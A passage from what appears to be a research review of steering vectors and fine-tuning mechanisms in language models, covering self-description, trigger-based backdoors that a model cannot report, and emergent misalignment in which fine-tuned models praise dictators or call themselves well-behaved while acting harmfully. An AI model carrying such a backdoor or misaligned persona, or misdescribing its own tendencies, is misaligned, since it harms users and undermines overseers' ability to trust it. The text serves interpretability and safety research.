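Where the researchers added the vector also matters. For the risk task, they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the question was. For the cities and functions tasks, they added it only at the codename's tokens, so the vector acts more like a new meaning for a word than like a general change in the model, and the researchers' choice of tokens is part of the mechanism. A vector that made every token slightly more like "Tokyo" would be a different and less plausible explanation.

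The evidence about what the vectors mean comes mainly from the risk task, where the words closest to the safety vector included words for caution. The interim report adds that "thrilling" and "exhilarating" were among the furthest away. Even the closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so the evidence is the number of top words that share a meaning. The proportion of recognisable words was highest roughly where the adapters worked best.

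Vectors trained from scratch were harder to interpret. The list for one safety vector began with "titleImageUrl", though it also contained a Chinese word for "reduce". The list for the Tokyo vector included fragments such as "teger" and "URI". This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because comparing a vector with the output vocabulary shows which words it would promote if no later layers processed it, and most of the network comes after layers 2 and 15, where these vectors were added.

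### Why one vector would generalise

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that training finds a vector that reaches a concept the model's circuits already use, which would explain the generalisation in the city codename example. Before fine-tuning, the word "Tokyo" produces activations from which other parts of the model can work out distances, the country and the local food, but "City 12345" does not. Training rewards the model for correct distances, and one way to get them is to make the codename produce activations like those of "Tokyo". The circuits for countries and food can use the same activations, so the model can also answer questions about those, although no training example included any.

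A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Connecting the Dots* proposed much the same idea before the Gemma experiments. The commenter argued that GPT-4 can already discuss the function x − 176 when it appears in a prompt, so the model must already represent it, and fine-tuning only has to link the function's new name to that representation.

This explains why the vector would generalise once training had found it. Simple arithmetic suggests why training would find it. The risk dataset in the interim report had 288 questions, and the researchers trained on 80 per cent of them, or about 230. Suppose each question pushes the vector one unit along a shared risk direction and one unit along a direction specific to that question. The shared pushes add up to 230 units. The others point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about √230, or 15 units. A direction that helps with every example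 can therefore dominate quickly, provided the model already has one. This is only a rough picture, because real training takes many small steps and each changes the next. Another commenter makes a similar point, that the general solution is simpler and that training can find it at least if the model represents the concept linearly.

The hypothesis relies on what the model learned in its original training, which is harder to explain. The Gemma experiments do not explain how the model came to represent Tokyo, or why the circuits for distance and food use the same representation.

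The one-vector explanation also doesn't predict which concept a dataset will bring out. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using about a hundred examples for each. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both models' political answers changed a good deal, but in similar ways and in no clear political direction. For example, both supported gun rights and abortion more strongly than the original model did.

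Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, and notes that they had also become less coherent. A single vector for "having opinions" could have caused the shared part of the change, though Terry looked only at the models' answers. But anyone using the one-vector hypothesis to predict the result would probably have named a different concept.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that one representation serves both prediction and description. If it did, a model that had learned a function well should usually be able to define it. In the same LessWrong discussion, one author compared how well each fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model predicted a function outside the range of its training inputs with how well it defined the function, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75x accurately for inputs within the training range, but its attempts at a definition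 included 3.5x, 2x and 15.72x. Another author noted that models learn the training task much more reliably than they learn to describe the function in words. Noise in both measures would lower the correlation, but it should still be higher than this if the simplest version of the hypothesis is right.

### Different vectors for the same concept

The obvious candidate for a codename's vector is the average activation for "London" across many sentences minus the activation for the codename that stands for London. Wang and colleagues found that adding this vector works in early layers. The vectors learned in training also work, but they have very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, as do vectors from different runs of the Functions task with each other. Agreement was better on the risk task, where the interim report gives a similarity of about 0.5 between a safety vector trained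 from scratch and the one averaged from an adapter.

This looks like a serious problem for the claim that training finds *the* vector for a concept, but low similarity is compatible with a shared part. Suppose two vectors are v₁ = s + n₁ and v₂ = s + n₂, where s is the useful part they share, and n₁ and n₂ are useless parts at right angles to s and to each other. If s has length 1 and each useless part has length 3, then

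cos(v₁, v₂) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Both vectors contain all of s, but they point in nearly unrelated directions. Training puts little pressure on a vector to lose a part that neither helps nor hurts. Shafran and Geva's finding that a model's output responds to only a few dozen directions at a time suggests that many directions are available for such parts.

The vectors may instead have no useful part in common. Later layers could turn quite different activations into the same concept, much as they do with the words "car" and "automobile". The interim report leans towards this explanation, proposing that many equivalent directions steer towards safety. Testing the vectors with their shared part removed would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, an individual vector is a poor guide to how the model represents the concept, so it supports the control claim better than the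 representation claim.

Work on invented words supports the account of codenames. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only the vector that represents it. Each training example paired a request using the new word with an answer of the intended kind, such as a flattering or a wrong one. Across seven such concepts, using the word closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour shown in the training examples.

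Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what each word meant, which it had not been trained to do. It described the word that produced wrong answers as meaning answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. To check the descriptions, the team put them into the prompt in place of the invented words. The longer descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, so by this test they were mostly accurate. They were much less accurate for one concept, overuse of the word "like", where the invented word closed the whole gap and its description closed only 32 per cent. In that case, the vector changed the model's behaviour in a way the model could not fully describe.

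Some of the descriptions worked for no reason apparent to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model from Google. A vector may therefore activate a somewhat different concept from the one the researchers had in mind.

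### Can a vector make a model describe itself?

A model shows behavioural self-awareness when it accurately describes a tendency that it learned in training without seeing a description of it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, from November 2025, extends the Gemma work to two more behaviours. One is writing insecure code, in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The other is playing a game, in Gemma-2-27B, where the model tries to get another player to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. The study also repeats the risk task on Gemma-2-9B. The numbers below are the proportions of answers that correctly reflected the trained behaviour.

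| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector does nearly as well as full LoRA on risk and code, and somewhat worse on the word game. This replication is useful because it covers other models and behaviours, and because all-layer training worked here. The extracted vectors are weaker evidence about mechanism than the result from Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapters, because a rank-one adapter can write along only one direction.

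The study found no general vector for self-awareness. The vectors for risk and for insecure code, both trained in the same Qwen model, had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. The risk vectors scored about 0.2 on questions about code, and the code vectors scored about 0.1 on questions about risk. These low scores show that the high scores in the table depend on using the vector for the behaviour the questions ask about.

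Alternatively, the vector may simply push the model towards risk, and the model's statements about itself may follow from that. The interim report tested this by rewording its ten questions about the model to remove the word "you". The steering vector had much the same effect on the reworded questions, and in roughly the same layers where it affected choices between options. The researchers concluded that there was probably no separate mechanism for awareness.

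If that is right, the model may be answering questions about itself without any knowledge of itself. Many of the test questions allow only a word or a number, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that makes risky words more likely whenever risk comes up would produce high scores on them. The training answers were single letters, so the model must still have learned something about the meaning of the options. But it could score well on such questions merely by expressing its tendency, without detecting it.

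### When behaviour and self-description separate

If one vector always produced both a behaviour and the matching self-description, the two should change together. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that they often do. Models that had become harmful after fine-tuning gave themselves higher harmfulness ratings than the original models gave themselves. These self-ratings averaged 0.62 after training on false trivia but only 0.36 after training on insecure code, compared with 0.04 for the original models.

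Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96 per cent of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved description every time. Yet the security and legal models were among the most harmful of the six, giving harmful answers to 97 and 92 per cent of questions respectively when the team sampled ten answers to each question and kept the worst.

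In one study, a Qwen model trained on insecure code correctly describes its code as insecure. In another, a related model trained on the same kind of data describes itself as well-behaved in general. Training can evidently affect a model's descriptions of a narrow habit more than its descriptions of its character.

A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. This does not rule out a single added vector. If r is the direction for behaviour and q the one for self-assessment, training could add

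v = a r + b q

and the two numbers a and b would set the two effects separately. The financial data might produce large values of both, and the legal data a large a and a small b. The smaller rise in self-rated harm in the legal, security and code models, to between 0.28 and 0.41 from a baseline of 0.04, would fit this. But on this account the self-description no longer follows automatically from the behaviour. It needs its own component, and the data decides how large that is.

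The timing of learning suggests the same conclusion. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a paper on training models to report what they have learned, describes self-awareness without such training as unreliable. Atkinson and colleagues watched it develop in Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but only 0.25 with its own account of those choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose just as well, but their accounts ended up somewhat negatively correlated with their choices.

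The accurate and inaccurate models also differed internally. The team estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 models with accurate reports, both contributions peaked at layer 38. In 32 matched models with inaccurate reports, contributions to reporting still peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49, too late to affect the reports. The average cosine similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis requires a representation that both tasks use, and in these models one formed only when training placed the preferences in early enough layers.

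## How can a constant vector produce conditional behaviour, and what can it not do?

A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it seems suited to behaviours that don't depend on the prompt, such as a general taste for risk. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 12B a task in which it had to pick the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden condition a backdoor.

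The team trained one vector and added it at the last token before every answer, whether or not the trigger was present. On new examples of the same kind, the model almost always chose correctly. But it could not report the backdoor, and it did worse than the original model on questions about it. LoRA failed in the same way, so the result does not show that this failure is specific to single vectors.

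### Why a constant can have a variable effect

If everything after the edited layer were linear, the vector would have the same effect on every prompt. For a matrix A,

A(h + v) = Ah + Av

and the extra term Av does not depend on h. Even so, a constant effect can look conditional. Suppose that the score of the risky option minus that of the safe one is −1 with the trigger and −5 without it. Adding 3 gives 2 and −2, so the model now takes the risk only when the trigger is present. The trigger must already have tilted the model towards risk for this to work, and the gap of 4 between the two kinds of prompt stays the same.

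In a non-linear network, adding a constant vector can widen the gap between the outputs with and without a trigger. For example, a neuron might output max(0, x − 3), where x is 2 with the trigger and 0 without it. The neuron outputs 0 in both cases. Adding 2 to x in both cases makes it output 1 with the trigger and still 0 without it.

Both examples work only if information about the trigger has already reached the last token. Wang and colleagues propose that the vector makes the model move this information there through attention.

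An attention layer contains several units called heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the last token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j, which gives each token a score:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √m

Here m is the number of entries in the query. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

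and sums the tokens' values in proportion to these weights. The query is a matrix Q times the last token's activation. Leaving out the rescaling step, adding v to the activation adds Qv to the query, and the scores become

sⱼ′ = sⱼ + (Qv · kⱼ) / √m

The vector is constant, but the extra term depends on each token's key. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) derives the same formula for vectors added directly to queries. It points out that raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so the vector redirects attention only if the extra term differs between tokens. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding one vector to all the keys does not change the weights, for the same reason.

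Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, so that each has a weight of 0.1, and one of them is the trigger. If v raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the others alone, the trigger's weight becomes

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 54.6 / 63.6 ≈ 0.86

If the trigger's value has a component of 5 along a risk direction and the other values have none, the head's output along that direction rises from 0.5 to 4.3. In a prompt without the trigger, the scores and the head's output stay the same.

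On this account, the vector works like a search term. Wang and colleagues added it only at the last token, so it could not change the trigger's activations. The trigger's value must therefore already push towards risk in the unmodified model, or contain something that later layers can turn into such a push. They suggest that some of these values happen to line up with the risk direction.

To test the idea, the researchers ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's queries with those from a run without it. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which they describe as preliminary evidence. The result shows that the backdoor needs the altered queries, which is evidence against the vector simply shifting the two options' scores by a constant amount. It doesn't show that the extra attention goes to the trigger, or that the trigger's value points towards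 risk.

The account might also explain why the model could not report the backdoor. A question about backdoors does not contain the trigger, so the altered query has no trigger to match. An ordinary risk vector, by contrast, pushes the model towards risk on every prompt, including questions about the model itself.

Other steering vectors seem to rely much less on redirecting attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied only refusal, steering three models towards and away from it. Holding all the attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only 8.8 per cent on average, whereas holding the value vectors fixed reduced it by 64 per cent. The steering vectors had to change the models' behaviour on every prompt, so they did not have to single out a token.

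Redirecting attention can also impair a model. In the models that Luo and colleagues studied, fewer than 30 tokens in a context of about 250 received 80 per cent of the attention. Steering the queries often moved attention away from these tokens, and the models became worse at reasoning and retrieving information. Removing the parts of the vectors that most redirected attention restored these abilities but also removed most of the steering effect.

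### Task vectors and the rank-one limit

Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, shows more clearly what a constant vector cannot do. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model can continue with "light". Researchers can copy the activation at the last arrow and use it to replace the activation at the arrow in a new prompt, such as "big →". The model then often gives the opposite of "big", even though the new prompt contains no examples. The copied activation, called a task vector, replaces an activation instead of adding to it, but like a steering vector it is the same for every input.

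Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. They support this by analysing simplified transformers, whose attention uses the scores directly instead of converting them into weights. A one-layer model of this kind in effect builds a matrix from the example inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, then applies it to the new input z. Each example contributes a term proportional to (xᵢ · z) yᵢ, which is a rank-one matrix applied to z. Ten examples can therefore produce a matrix of rank ten, but a task vector that acts as one example can supply only rank one.

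This matters for tasks that must map in both directions, such as swapping the case of letters, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If x and y are the non-zero vectors for the two letters, the matrix W must satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can do this only if y = x or y = −x.

The proof is short. A rank-one matrix has the form Wz = (a · z) b, so all its outputs are multiples of b. Both x and y are outputs, so y = cx for some number c. Then

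x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

which means that c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1. In both of these cases a suitable matrix exists, namely Wz = c (x · z) x / ‖x‖².

The team tested the prediction on Llama-7B, using task vectors from prompts with ten examples. The table shows some of the accuracies. Its last column gives the model's accuracy on the two-way task with the ten examples in the prompt and no task vector.

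| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Present to past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The clearest result is for letter case, where the model with the task vector could find the right letter but not the right case. The evidence from French and the past tense is weaker, because the model also did much worse on the two-way versions of these tasks when it had the examples. Copying corresponds to y = x, and Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as y = −x.

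Taken literally, though, the rank-one account predicts too many failures. A rank-one matrix maps every input onto one line, so it could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, unless the vectors for "A" and "B" lay on the same line. Yet Llama-7B converted 91 per cent of letters to upper case with a task vector, so the rest of the network must be doing more than applying a rank-one matrix.

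Alternatively, the vector may select an operation the model already has, such as "make this upper case". Giving the opposite of a word is one operation whichever word of the pair is given, which would explain why antonyms work. The model may have no single operation for swapping case, and it may be able to swap case when shown examples only because it can attend to examples of both directions.

Using more vectors improved accuracy slightly. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B prompts with several examples and put a different task vector at every arrow, instead of one at the last arrow. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent.

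### Letting the shift depend on the input

In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) measured how much a task vector loses by being constant. For each of eight text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, they recorded how about 30 examples in the prompt changed Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activation, and then tried to reproduce this change without the examples.

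| Method | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No examples and no vector | 63.5 |
| Fixed vector (the average change) | 55.7 |
| Linear map of the activation | 75.2 |
| Two-layer neural network | 77.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 82.7 |

The fixed vector performed worse than no vector, probably because it was added after the final layer. At that point the model only converts the activation into token scores, which is a linear step. The vector therefore shifts each label's score by an amount that is the same for every text, so it can favour "positive" over "negative" in all reviews but can't help tell the reviews apart.

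An older method, which puts a fixed task vector into a layer chosen for each task, reached 70.8 per cent on the same tests. It obtains its vectors differently, so the comparison is only rough, but the result is what one would expect if the layers after the vector produce the part of the behaviour that depends on the input.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is the same as changing a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. Fine-tuning can also change the matrices, and the effect of that depends on the input. If W becomes W + ΔW, its output for an activation h changes by ΔWh. Moving the activation by Δh instead changes the output by WΔh. The two changes match only if

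WΔh = ΔWh

so the shift Δh generally has to vary with h. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this comparison to a whole MLP, for small changes. In their theory, "steering" therefore means adding a linear function of the activation, which is more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

They also show that, within one layer, steering and changing the MLP's output matrix can express different functions. Changing the matrix affects the MLP's output F(x) but not the incoming residual stream x, while steering after the MLP affects the whole sum x + F(x). In their example, x is a single number and F(x) = max(0, x), so x + F(x) is −1 when x is −1 and 4 when x is 2. Suppose the outputs should instead be −0.5 and 4.

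| Change | Function | Output for −1 | Output for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | −1 | 4 |
| Fixed vector | x + F(x) + 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear steering | 0.5 (x + F(x)) | −0.5 | 2 |
| Output weights | x + αF(x) | −1 | 2 + 2α |
| Linear steering and output weights | 0.5 (x + 3F(x)) | −0.5 | 4 |

None of the single changes gives both outputs for any choice of numbers, but steering and a weight change together do. The example leaves out later layers and changes to the weights inside F, either of which might make up for the difference.

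On real tasks, fixed vectors can come close to fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained one vector per layer in four models, on six benchmarks that included common-sense questions and mathematics. Each model's average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning. When they used a rank-one map at every layer instead, which let the strength of the shift vary with the input, the gap was 0.9 to 2.8 points. The map did better than the vector in three of the four models and slightly worse in the other.

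This is a much smaller advantage for input-dependent shifts than Kwon and colleagues found. The studies differ in their tasks and training methods, and also in where they placed the vectors. Here, every vector except the last was followed by layers that could make its effect depend on the input. The gaps from full fine-tuning are also large on some tasks, despite the averages. On a task with long nested lists of operations, Qwen3 4B with fixed vectors scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning, and with rank-one maps it scored 13.5 points below.

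### What one vector can carry

A single vector can in principle produce conditional behaviour if the network already represents the condition and can already give each response. In the backdoor task, Gemma could already distinguish the trigger from other words and choose either option, so the vector only had to make the choice depend on the trigger. It is harder to predict whether a vector can make the network perform a task such as swapping case, because that depends on which operations the network has and whether one vector can select them.

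A vector cannot carry much new information. A vector of 5120 16-bit numbers holds about 82,000 bits. A list of 10,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers contains about 332,000 bits, so no training method could store the whole list in that vector.

A small change to an activation can have a large effect on what the rest of the network computes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. In a Qwen model, they edited the activation at one written state so that it represented a different state, without changing the text. In cases where the two states led to different results, the model's next state followed from the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2 per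 cent for random edits of the same rank.

When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. The edit contained nothing about the next move, so the network must have computed the result with the rule it had learned. One or two directions were enough for the full effect.

The same researchers found that steering can succeed without putting the network into a state it would normally reach. They tested function vectors, which are task vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads, on changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating into Spanish in Llama. They added each vector to prompts whose examples had mismatched answers. The vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change that correct examples made at the layer where they were added. Scaled down to the length of that typical change,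 they had little effect.

Copying in the activation from a prompt with correct examples at just one layer did not work either. It had less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying at that layer and all later ones. This suggests that the models normally use the examples over many layers, and that a vector added at one layer has to be unusually large to make up for the missing information. In these two cases, an added vector can control the behaviour, but the unedited model does not perform the task through a shift of this kind at that layer.

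## Does broad misalignment after narrow training come from one direction?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators and suggesting crimes. They called this *emergent misalignment*. As a control, they trained another model on much the same code, presented as material for a security course. That model showed little of the broad misalignment, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. The implied intention behind the code seems to matter.

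Most later studies copy the team's way of judging answers. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a set of 48. The percentages in this section can therefore be compared only with others from the same experiment.

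A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Some models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

### Two accounts of the breadth

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. One is the inference account, in which the training data serves as evidence about who is speaking. Language models learn from text by many authors, and an author who is reckless about medicine is more likely to be reckless about money. Training on bad medical advice therefore shifts the model's estimate of the kind of author it is writing as, and the model uses that estimate on every subject. The security course fits this account because it gives an innocent reason for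 writing insecure code.

On the accumulation account, misalignment spreads beyond the training task as a side effect of optimisation. Training changes the weights in whatever way makes the bad answers more likely, and some of those changes also affect unrelated behaviour.

The accounts differ over whether the link between bad advice and general misbehaviour exists before fine-tuning. They are still partly compatible, because even if the model already represents kinds of author, training will use that representation only if doing so makes the training answers more probable.

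### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for representations that control broad misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with each of the 1000 features that had increased the most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

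The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The OpenAI team proposes that the model learns such characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad answers more probable.

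This supports the inference account, but it does not suggest that the misalignment comes from one direction. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. Each dataset also activated its own mixture of features, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual.

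OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that became less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, without making their answers incoherent. But subtracting features in this group from the original model often had little effect. Losing the assistant's usual character is apparently not enough to cause misalignment, so fine-tuning seems to make at least two changes.

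Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They steered with about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. As a control, they used features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most, which is a stricter comparison than a random vector. In Gemma 2 9B, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 4.63 per cent for the selected features and 0.06 per cent for the random ones.

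The three strongest features in that model each produced a different kind of misalignment in response to the same prompt: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, lectures on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. How strongly a feature caused misalignment also did not predict how well it could be used to remove misalignment from a fine-tuned model. Many directions can raise the misalignment score without being the one that fine-tuning used.

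### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Features found by comparing a misaligned model with the original might only describe the outcome of training. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model first wrote answers under a neutral instruction. It then processed each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker.

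For each of four subjects, including code and sport, Nadaf reduced these differences to four main directions at right angles to one another. All the sums of such directions form a subspace. If u₁ to u₄ are the directions for one subject and v₁ to v₄ those for another, the overlap between the subspaces is

(1/4) × the sum of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² over all 16 pairs

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces it averages 4/5120, or 0.00078. The overlap between Nadaf's subspaces averaged 0.513, so the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject.

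Subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more (0.801), so this kind of sharing isn't specific to character. But when Nadaf compared the parts common to all subjects, about 82 per cent of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, which means tone alone doesn't explain the persona result.

Nadaf's ablation test, described earlier, removed this persona subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace made almost no difference. Adding the persona subspace to the original model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers at rates of 0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. The subspace overlaps with a known direction for the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part outside that overlap still left no misaligned answers.

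A third experiment gave a different result. At each step, training calculates a gradient, which determines how to change each weight. Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would let the matrices write along the persona subspace. This had no effect, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. (These two runs trained fewer matrices than the ablation experiment, so the two experiments are not an exact pair.)

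The results are compatible because a network has many layers. Suppose the restricted weight changes can't write along r but can write along q, and a later layer responds to q by writing along r. Activations will still move along r. Ablation blocks this route because it removes the component along r wherever Nadaf applies it. So the persona vector can appear in the activations without training adding it directly, contrary to the simplest version of the mechanism claim.

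The study covers one model at one size, trained only with LoRA, and it tests a subspace at several layers rather than a single direction. The loss of the narrow bad advice under ablation is also hard to interpret because, as Nadaf points out, the same alignment score measures both the narrow and the broad behaviour. A network that cannot represent a reckless adviser may be unable to learn to be one in any subject, in which case the experiment does not isolate what makes the behaviour spread.

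The evidence for the inference account is also weaker than the ablation result suggests. The security-course control did not reduce misalignment in this model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more for the insecure version. But the difference was about 7 per cent of the effect that both versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat data pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code. So some of the movement towards misalignment seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

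### The training method can decide whether a model uses the direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that bad data does not always activate the persona direction, even if that direction exists before fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment in about 22 per cent of answers.

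Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has little capacity to learn the narrow task, so it reuses the persona, while full fine-tuning can build a separate solution for insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent with a rank-one adapter to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, which fits this idea. But smaller Qwen models did not show this decline, and the higher-rank adapters also learned the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

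A rank-one adapter may produce broad misalignment partly because it has rank one. If so, its success shows that a simple change is enough to cause broad misalignment, but it is a poor guide to what less restricted training does.

Trying to keep a model away from the direction can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona vector throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24 to 50 per cent in a smaller one. Subtracting random vectors left it at or below its starting level. Nadaf reports that they attribute the rise to subtraction pushing the component along the direction below zero, which training then compensates for. Ablation instead resets the component to zero, regardless of how training changes it.

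### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* which parts of the network produce the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they defined the direction as the difference between its mean layer-23 activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted the output of one fine-tuned attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in that direction.

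Haseeb and Tahir tested 368 heads in each copy, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. To test whether the top five heads matter, they replaced those heads' outputs in each copy with the original model's while the copy wrote its answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
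| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and the answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned copies. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one copy to another and measured how strongly the recipient preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the transplant restored 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the recipient's own heads.

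A claim about mechanism needs evidence like this, which identifies parts of the network that write the direction and shows that the behaviour depends on them. The evidence is still modest, because the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The top five heads also moved the original model's activations only about a fifth of the way to those of the medical copy, and about half of the way to those of the other two copies, so much of the shift comes from elsewhere.

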